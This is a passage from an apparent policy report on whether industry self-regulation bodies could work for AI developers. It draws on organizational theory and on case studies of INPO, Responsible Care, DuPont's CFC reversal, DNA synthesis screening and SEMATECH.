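| Different | Conjugate: a chip designer and its manufacturer | Organic: hospitals, insurers, drug companies and regulators in one health system |

An organizational matrix is closest to the organic type. A group made up of only the leading AI developers would be confederate. It could agree quickly because it is small, but it couldn't bind outsiders such as the cloud companies.

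### Conditions for collaboration

In 1985 the management scholar Barbara Gray asked what makes collaboration possible when members have few existing ties and no single organization or oligopoly can manage the problem. A New Zealand *review of collaborative governance* repeats a definition of collaboration that Gray also used, "the pooling of appreciations and/or tangible resources", where an appreciation is an understanding of the situation. An AI developer could pool appreciations by reporting an accident to its rivals, or resources by lending chips for shared safety research.

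Gray divided the process into three stages, each with its own conditions:

- To define the problem, the parties have to recognize that they depend on one another and accept one another's right to take part. They also need to expect more benefit than cost, and someone they trust has to bring them together.
- To agree on a direction, they need some values in common and enough balance of power that one party can't dictate the result.
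- To build a lasting structure, they have to go on depending on one another and settle who holds which powers. A legal mandate can help.

Organizations have to recognize that they depend on one another. In the fishing example, every fleet depends on the others' restraint, but a captain whose nets are still full may not believe it. An AI accident can make this dependence visible, as a bad catch does, but by then it may have done serious harm.

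A common enemy can also bring rivals together. *Fighting a Common Foe* studies American activists who wanted the right to run low-power FM radio stations and who competed with one another over resources and ideology. It argues that a collective strategy could work among such groups only if they saw themselves as one group fighting a stronger enemy.

For AI developers, the choice of enemy would matter a great deal. Uniting against the danger of uncontrolled AI gives American companies a reason to slow down together, while uniting against China gives them a reason to hurry.

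### Writing scenarios together

Scenario planning suits competitors looking for common ground because none of them has to concede that a rival's forecast is right. They may still agree that several futures are plausible and that one of them would be bad for everybody, and they can then discuss how to prevent it. Ramírez and Selsky (2016), in *Strategic Planning in Turbulent Environments*, connect scenario planning to Emery and Trist's theory, which they contrast with conventional strategy based on neoclassical economics.

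*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which scenario planning increased trust between participants and broadened their view of what was important. People who only receive the finished scenarios may be less impressed. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a team chosen from outside the leadership took commercial spaceflight seriously in the three scenarios it wrote. In 2006 the center's leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own, assuming the center would stay dominant. They later adopted some of the team's ideas, including partnerships with industry.

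Making scenarios compulsory doesn't solve this problem. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated the work as "box-ticking". The companies' scenarios used such different temperatures and data that investors could hardly compare them. An AI safety body that required scenarios from its members would need to set common assumptions and ask which decisions the scenarios had changed.

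### When collaboration fails

McCann and Selsky (1984), in *Hyperturbulence and the Emergence of Type 5 Environments*, describe hyperturbulence, the condition in which change and complexity exceed the combined capacity of a field's members to adapt. Members respond by partitioning the field to protect what capacity they have. The more capable withdraw into a social enclave and keep their resources for one another. Those left outside are in a social vortex, where conditions get worse.

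Suppose new AI models expose weaknesses in the software of 100 organizations, each of which needs a security team, but only 60 teams exist. The richest 60 organizations hire them all, and the other 40 have no protection. This may be a sensible use of scarce skills if a team can't usefully be split between organizations. But if a bank in the protected enclave depends on a small supplier in the unprotected vortex, attackers can reach the bank through the supplier.

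Babüroğlu's *The vortical environment* describes a different kind of failure, in which a system is stuck partway through a change and its members are split into hostile camps, each sure that it has the only answer. The outside world keeps changing, but the members put all their effort into blocking one another. Even power sharing makes things worse, since each camp uses its share to obstruct the rest.

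In his later account, nobody inside such a system is neutral enough to settle the conflict, so help has to come from outside. The members must also see that nobody can win, and then hand over much of their control to a wider network. That network has to exist before the crisis, because hostile camps are unlikely to build one during it.

Merrelyn Emery considers the vortical environment a limiting case that real situations can only approach. Even so, a body that leaves out weaker parties risks creating a vortex around its enclave, and one that gives every member a veto risks stalemate, so the two failures call for opposite precautions.

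### Objections

Collaboration among companies can easily become a cartel. An agreement to train fewer models could protect the public from a dangerous technology, protect profits from competition, or both. Trist saw a related danger in what he called corporatism, in which bureaucratically organized industries might lead a country toward totalitarianism.

He proposed participation and democratic control, while Emery and Trist proposed dissimilar membership. Customers and independent researchers, for example, have little reason to support a price agreement and can expose one. But a mixed membership protects only the groups that belong to it. If developers, chip designers and cloud companies all gain from keeping out newcomers, including all three won't help the newcomers. A public authority that can examine the agreement is probably a better safeguard, and in the United States antitrust law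 already makes some agreements among rivals risky without government support.

A matrix can also exclude weaker parties, because its members decide who belongs. Babüroğlu wants organizers to map everyone who affects the problem or suffers from it, and to revise the map as new parties appear. Participants are supposed to set aside privileges of role and status, but that is hard for a start-up that rents its chips from another member. It may stay silent in meetings even though it is formally equal, so it needs a way to object without risking its supply.

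The hardest objection to answer is that building these institutions takes too long. Trist learned in Canada that haste can backfire. A federal labor minister tried to set up a formal partnership of management, unions and government to improve working life. The national labor congress refused to work with the government while price controls lasted, and the provinces objected because labor relations were mostly their responsibility. Trist called the plan an attempt at "instant institutionalization". After it failed, he and others made faster progress by building a network of local projects, but that still took years.

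Adding members also slows decisions if all of them have to agree. If ten members each have an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all ten will accept it only 35 percent of the time. If eight votes are enough, it passes 93 percent of the time. But up to two members may then have to follow a rule they opposed, which they will do only if leaving would be worse for them.

Emery and Trist never claimed that a matrix would make other measures unnecessary. For example, a government could impose a temporary limit, or a company could act alone, while a slower body works out lasting rules. If dangerous AI is only a year or two away, governments and companies will have to rely mostly on these faster measures, and a matrix can help mainly by building on relationships that already exist.

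### A checklist

None of these writers drew up a single list of requirements, but together their work implies six:

| What the institution needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of member with linked fates, including those who could undo an agreement and those it would harm | Only direct rivals belong, or an important outsider can ignore the result |
| Shared aims definite enough to decide who and what belongs | Any company can join without changing its conduct |
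| No dominant member or funder | One company can stop an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money |
| Real authority over a few matters that members have agreed to give up | Members follow the rules only when it costs them nothing |
| Its own ability to watch trends, share information and investigate common problems | It learns of an accident from the newspapers |
| A way to settle disputes and revise rules in time | One veto can block a decision until events have overtaken it |

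## Industry safety bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

Two American industries set up their own safety bodies after disasters turned much of the public against every company in them. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO meets most of the checklist's requirements, though not the one for a varied membership, and nuclear power became much safer. Responsible Care met few of the requirements at first, and its results were mixed.

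### A shared reputation

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) traces Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, to the reputation that chemical companies shared. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished its owner from the rest of the industry, and the major companies realized that they could do little about the decline on their own.

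Nuclear operators depended on one another even more. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after Three Mile Island, although orders had been declining before the accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of INPO, takes its title from this dependence.

When companies share a reputation, each has a stronger reason to want the others to be careful than to be careful itself. Suppose a company can spend $5 million a year on safety and prevent a loss of trust that would cost its industry $20 million, divided among companies in proportion to their size. A company with 1 percent of the industry would save itself only $200,000, so it is better off leaving the spending to others. A company with 30 percent would save itself $6 million, so it comes out ahead by spending the money even if no other company does.

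King and Lenox expected very large companies such as DuPont to be in this position. They found that larger and better-known companies, and those that made little besides chemicals, were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990. But so were companies that polluted more than others of their size and type, which had the most to learn from the program and the most to gain from looking like everyone else.

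Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three ways a self-regulation program can fail. Poor performers may join to hide their records, members may stop trying once they are in, and outsiders may enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, adds that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it. An association that imposes strict rules therefore risks losing members. In her account, associations have taken that risk only in industries the public considers dangerous or out of control.

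### How INPO inspects a plant

In 2010 INPO had 26 members, which ran all 104 American power reactors. It sends a team of around 20 people to inspect each plant about once every two years. Some are permanent staff, some are on loan from utilities for a year or two, and the rest come from other utilities for that visit only. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site, where it examines maintenance, training and management and watches the operators handle simulated emergencies.

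More than 13,000 utility employees had served on these teams by 2010, according to testimony by James Ellis, then INPO's president. The consultancy StoneTurn reprinted the testimony in a study for a federal commission. Team members take good ideas back to their own plants, so an inspection can improve those plants as well as the one inspected.

INPO gives each plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5, which means the plant should not be running. Once a year the president of INPO meets the members' chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's rating. Anyone whose plant has a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates the plants that earned a 1.

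INPO's inspections did not originally include ratings. After the first few rounds, INPO saw that some members were ignoring its findings, so it asked a group of senior executives to review its work. They recommended tougher language and a numerical score. INPO also began sending each full report only to the utility concerned, instead of to the whole industry. Ellis credits this confidentiality with making people franker about their problems. INPO still circulates the lessons of an inspection, with the plant's name removed.

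The drawback of secrecy is that neighbors, journalists and researchers can't see a plant's rating. INPO relies on the opinion of about two dozen chief executives instead of public opinion.

### The insurer and the regulator

A low rating also costs money. Operators have to insure their plants, and they do so through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. It insures only INPO members and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that resigned over a bad rating would therefore risk losing its insurance, which may explain why none has left.

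Besides the insurer, plant owners answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Its importance became clear at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. They sent letters, scheduled extra inspections and met managers from the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, but did not get a satisfactory response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

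People in the industry took this as proof of INPO's power. But INPO had complained for more than two years before the NRC acted, so peer pressure alone had not been enough. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet."

Still, operators have sometimes complied with INPO without an order from the NRC. Ellis testified that several times in INPO's first 15 years, its pressure led operators to shut down a reactor or delay restarting it until they had fixed a problem. They did this even though an idle reactor earns nothing. In a later presentation on why INPO works, Ellis also credited a single strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory.

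### Thirty years of safety indicators

Ellis gave these figures for a typical American reactor:

| Indicator | Early 1980s | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns a year | 7 | 0 |
| Electricity generated, as a share of the maximum possible | 63 percent | Over 91 percent |
| Workers' combined exposure to radiation | Six times the later level | One sixth of the earlier level |

StoneTurn's own review is consistent with the general picture. Its researchers found that automatic shutdowns and activations of emergency safety systems had both fallen by more than 90 percent since Three Mile Island, but they had only six weeks for the study and couldn't get an interview with anyone at INPO.

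A reactor shuts itself down when its instruments detect something abnormal, so fewer shutdowns suggest that operators are keeping it under better control. Shutdown counts don't directly measure the chance of a meltdown, but meltdowns are too rare for counting them to give a good estimate. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without another meltdown. Even if every reactor had a 1 in 4,500 chance of melting down each year, there would be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no meltdowns over that period.

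Serious problems also continued. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant regularly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) examined 14 special inspections that the NRC began in 2010 and concluded that plant owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated known safety problems.

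### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

Several other things changed over the same years. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and placed more inspectors at plants. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s, and their operators learned with practice. In the 1990s some states began to let the market set electricity prices, which rewarded owners who kept their reactors running. Owners also closed several troubled plants, which improved the industry average.

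Researchers would normally separate these causes by comparing members with non-members, but every operator joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, two economists who have studied Responsible Care, point out that this problem is common in industries with few companies. Rees relied on well over a hundred interviews instead. Interviews are a good way to learn how INPO changed managers' behavior, which Rees calls "communitarian regulation," but they can't establish how many of the seven yearly shutdowns INPO eliminated.

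A better test would compare plants with similar records to see whether those that had just missed a good rating improved faster afterwards, but INPO's confidentiality prevents outsiders from running it. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, given what happened at Peach Bottom and the shutdowns it obtained by itself, but nobody can say how much.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

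The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

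Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

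In 1992 an activist organization, the Public Interest Research Group, tested the program by calling 192 participating plants and asking nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent of the plants responded and 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

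### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American plants have to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's pollution from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual pollution was above or below that level.

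Responsible Care members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. King and Lenox also found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' rate rose by about 2 points.

This doesn't prove that the program made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during those years, so the comparison was based on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly.

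Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more directly with the problem that members had chosen to join. Their method relies on the fact that a parent company joins on behalf of all its plants. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow needs less extra effort to meet the program's standards and is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can compare plants like that one with similar plants outside the program.

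*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

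The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. But that would probably make the program look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a rise in pollution. The size of the effect is less certain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with fewer plants, found no clear effect in most estimates and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to plant size in some. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

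### What happened to accidents

The same two economists found a much more favorable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same period and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital.

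When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger figure assumes that pressure from pollution regulators influences whether a company joins but not how many accidents it has. That is doubtful, since a company under such pressure may also become more careful about leaks. But both methods find fewer accidents among members as a result of joining, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

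Members' own interests probably explain why the program did better with accidents than with pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. A program that offers advice but no penalties can help companies do what already benefits them. A similar body for AI developers might therefore do more to prevent model theft than to prevent harm that would fall mainly on the public.

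### Adding outside certification

In 1996 the association introduced visits by industry peers, which were not audits. When the activists repeated their telephone test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information. In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outsiders. The requirement took effect in 2005, and companies must renew their certificates every three years.

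Academic criticism seems to have contributed to the change. According to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's research played a direct role. When Lenox presented further results in 2002, a program official replied that the program had already replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system," according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox could do their research only because the government published every plant's emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

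Certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants in the same years. Serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

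Li and colleagues (2014) suggested that members were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, so certification added little. They also found that the program no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

Neither explanation works well for pollution, where members had plenty of room to improve. A likelier reason is that certifiers checked management systems. A company can have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. INPO's inspectors check both a plant's procedures and how well it runs, and a poor result leads to higher insurance premiums and an embarrassing meeting.

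### Where the two bodies differ

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the industry | Requires a federal license | Fairly open |
| Membership | Every operator | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies studied, including most of the largest |
| Inspection | A team of about 20 every two years | Self-assessment, with peer visits from 1996 |
| Penalties | A low rating in front of peers, higher premiums, pressure on managers | Expulsion, which the association did not use |
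| The state's role | The regulator can close a plant and consults INPO | Regulators enforce their own rules, separately from the program |
| One member's accident | Can threaten the whole industry | Damages the industry's reputation, but customers still need chemicals |

The nuclear and chemical safety bodies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters most. King and Lenox emphasize penalties and think informed outsiders may have to impose them. Experience with certification gives this view some support, since having outsiders check paperwork did not change much.

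Limited entry probably matters as well. INPO could insist on universal membership because nobody can run a reactor without a license and insurance. A chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could leave the association and keep selling chemicals, so even if the association had been willing to expel members, the threat would have been weak unless customers or regulators cared.

### Operators that did not compete

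INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. When it began, American utilities generally sold electricity in separate territories, at prices that state commissions set to cover the utilities' costs. So Duke Power did not lose customers by helping Philadelphia Electric run a better plant, and a utility could usually recover what it spent on safety through its rates.

INPO succeeded with members that were all the same kind of company, although Emery and Trist recommended dissimilar ones. This was partly because the utilities had separate territories and took almost no business from one another, so their fortunes were linked almost entirely by the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all.

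AI developers share dangers too, but they also take customers and researchers from one another. Borrowing inspectors from other members would be especially hard to copy. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks examining how Anthropic trains its models would learn secrets very valuable to her employer. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid this problem, but a chief executive may find their criticism easier to dismiss than that of two dozen peers.

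INPO's record is therefore good evidence that companies will inspect one another strictly when they share a serious danger, face a powerful regulator and lose little by helping each other. It is much weaker evidence that close rivals would do the same. Responsible Care is a better comparison in that respect because chemical companies compete, and its failure to reduce pollution is discouraging. But chemical companies had a less powerful regulator behind their program, and perhaps less to fear from one another's accidents.

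INPO has survived some competition. Since the late 1990s, many reactor owners have sold their electricity in wholesale markets instead of to captive customers, and INPO has kept inspecting them. These owners mostly sell at a common market price, though, so one plant rarely loses business because another has improved. INPO was also nearly 20 years old when this shift began. Its survival suggests that competition doesn't necessarily destroy an established safety body, but it doesn't show that rivals could create one.

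Nuclear power may soon provide a closer comparison. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction for the first time between June and early November 2026. If their developers sell power plants, they will compete for the same customers and have designs to keep secret. INPO would then need the cooperation of companies that, unlike the utilities of 1979, have something to lose by helping one another. Regulation is changing too. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the NRC's chairman defended using fixed thresholds for radiation doses instead of requiring doses to be as low as reasonably achievable, and denied that this lowers the standard.

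## Firms that helped change the rules of their industry

DuPont, an American chemical company, opposed limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than a decade. It then supported a treaty that cut every major producer's output, and promised to stop making CFCs. This is perhaps the best evidence against Emery and Trist's claim about turbulent fields. Whole industries set up the nuclear and chemical safety bodies, but in this case a single company seems to have helped change what all its competitors had to do.

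CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. This threat to the business came from scientific research rather than a competitor's move, so the CFC market had at least one mark of a turbulent field.

### DuPont's opposition

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also asked Congress to wait for that research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

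In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols. Other large customers followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, but European governments did not, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and other producers carried on. American companies lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

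When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and users. The pressure soon eased because new studies predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, all of which had proved too toxic or too expensive. In 1986, DuPont defended its earlier resistance by saying that ozone loss would be gradual and world production had not been growing.

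### The change of position

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to model the effects of CFC production, which was growing again, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

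Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. The EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within about ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

DuPont's chairman was still arguing against stronger limits in a letter to senators on March 4, 1988, according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFCs completely. It aimed to finish by the turn of the century and urged all countries to ratify the protocol, according to Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

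### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont credited the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. The timing supports that explanation, since the company reversed itself within a week of the panel's report. Science explains the 1986 change less well. Researchers were still arguing over whether CFCs or natural processes had caused the ozone hole, and European producers, who could read the same studies, accepted only limits that left room for some growth.

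DuPont also had a commercial reason to change. Its main CFCs earned little, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times as much. If DuPont sold a third of the quantity at five times the price, its revenue would rise by two thirds. But customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments removing CFCs from sale.

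Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes some writers' claim that substitutes were ready before the treaty and that it therefore demanded little. A 2021 version of the study compared 14 likely substitutes with similar chemicals that had no connection to ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the others, or by about 135 percent with a different method. The patents climbed over several years, whereas they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades but had not learned how toxic they were or how to adapt equipment to them. In March 1988 company officials told the Los Angeles Times that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away. DuPont therefore had a good chance of leading the new market but did not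 yet have a product ready for it.

The threat of American law best explains why DuPont wanted a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the settlement required a decision by 1986 on domestic production. The group has an interest in stressing its lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also found that industry officials thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless they acted. DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban that a rule for American companies alone would be costly. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

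### How much DuPont's conduct mattered

Governments decided what the treaty required, and American officials were already asking for deeper cuts than DuPont wanted. The company made agreement easier, though it didn't start the process. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, its argument that a phase-out was impractical became much weaker. Falkner (2005) similarly argues that firms help to create international rules because they direct the technology the rules depend on.

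The effect of DuPont's 1988 announcement is harder to judge. The head of the EPA called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes would come. An ICI manager saw no major shift, saying everyone already knew that CFCs were finished. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to the 1990 London agreement, in which governments decided to end CFC production by 2000. DuPont probably helped bring about a stricter treaty sooner, but it could hardly have ended CFC production by leaving the market on its own. If it had stopped production in 1985, competitors with spare capacity could have supplied its customers. The Montreal Protocol limited those competitors' production too, and restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

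The change also lasted. World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. Dugoua argues that a modest but binding cut made companies invest in substitutes, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made it easier for governments to agree on one.

### DNA made to order

A company that makes DNA to order can supply a vaccine researcher or someone trying to build a virus. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that in 2006 a reporter for The Guardian managed to order a piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London apartment.

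Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. They agreed to compare every order with a database of dangerous pathogens, check who was buying, and keep records for eight years. The IGSC's announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their combined share of world capacity at about 80 percent.

The consortium had grown to 40 members by 2025 (Diggans, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, 2025), but the industry had grown too. According to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), the consortium accounts for a majority of world capacity. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Even if all 40 members are among those 200, four in five providers are outside the consortium, though some of them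 screen anyway.

Share of capacity is a poor measure of safety here, because a terrorist needs only one careless supplier. IFP estimated that raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, but that protection improves rapidly above 50 or 60 percent. At that point, a buyer who can't tell which companies screen is likely to try one that does and may be reported.

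Companies outside the consortium have little reason to join. Comparing sequences is cheap, but checking a customer by hand costs about $14, and most of the benefit goes to the public. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem in which companies that skip the checks undercut those that do them. Joining also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep screening carefully. EBRC reported in 2022 that companies had to show they could screen when they joined, but didn't have to be tested again.

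The founders had more influence on governments than on their competitors. In 2010, a year after the consortium's protocol, the US government published voluntary guidance that closely resembled it. The government also influenced the companies, since they had consulted the FBI and other agencies for over three years beforehand.

A stronger rule came on November 5, 2026. A new White House policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded buyers remain exempt. Responsible suppliers have repeatedly asked for a law that covers everyone. In June 2026, the heads of the major AI companies and other signatories asked Congress for one in an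 open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Such a law would put almost no burden on AI companies, since it would regulate another industry.

Legislators will decide whether screening becomes universal. The founders kept screening for 17 years while competitors undercut them, which gave governments a working example to copy but did not by itself persuade most of the industry. American purchasing rules may persuade more companies. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad in this way, but warns that companies could capture the regulation they are asking for.

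### Chip makers that shared research

In 1987 and 1988, American chip makers were losing ground to Japanese competitors, and 14 of them formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the planned budget was $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Equipment and materials suppliers formed a sister organization with a seat on SEMATECH's board, so the membership was somewhat more varied than in a consortium made up only of competitors. The consortium turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States.

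SEMATECH tried to speed up progress across the whole American semiconductor industry, but it made no rules for outsiders. From 1992, one of its main aims was to shorten the time between new generations of manufacturing technology.

American chip makers recovered in the 1990s, and many people in the industry gave some of the credit to SEMATECH, a research consortium. A trade agreement with Japan and growing demand for personal computers may also have helped. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more on research or let them avoid duplicating it. They found that members spent somewhat less on research relative to sales and concluded that duplication had fallen. They thought this did not justify a public subsidy.

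Lower research spending doesn't necessarily mean less progress. If 14 companies each planned to spend $10 million on the same research project and instead share one, the industry saves $130 million and learns just as much. The study of chipmakers' spending also had serious errors. Its sample included companies that didn't make chips, and one estimate published as a fall of about 1 percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point. Flamm and Wang repeated the analysis with more companies and years, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

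The members' behavior is better evidence that they found SEMATECH useful. Managers at each company decided whether to stay. Three companies left in 1992, but the rest kept paying after federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, and paid more than before. This shows that competitors can sustain joint research, but nobody knows how much the research changed the industry's pace of progress.

### Attempts that failed

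DuPont helped to bring about the ozone rules but soon lost control of them. It planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs, and told Congress that HCFCs were necessary for the transition. Congress limited them anyway in 1990 and provided for an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont's substitute.

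A later attempt to change the rules largely failed in court. HFCs, which replaced many of the earlier chemicals, do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in newer coolants and sought the EPA's help in promoting them, The Intercept (2018) reported. Chemours and its competitor Honeywell backed a 2015 EPA rule that banned some uses of HFCs. In 2017 an appeals court rejected much of the rule because the law was written to replace chemicals that deplete ozone. The EPA gained clear authority over HFCs only in December 2020, when Congress passed a law that, according to Courthouse News, had support from both industry and environmental groups.

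### What the companies had in their favor

Three conditions recur, though not in every case:

| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | DNA screening | SEMATECH | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to comply and stay in business | Substitutes in development | Cheap sequence checks, dearer customer checks | Members gave up no product | Yes for outside testing, doubtful for a long slowdown |
| Few producers | Fewer than half a dozen major ones | Five with about 80 percent of capacity in 2009, about 200 providers now | 14 founding members | A few leaders, with Chinese rivals months behind |
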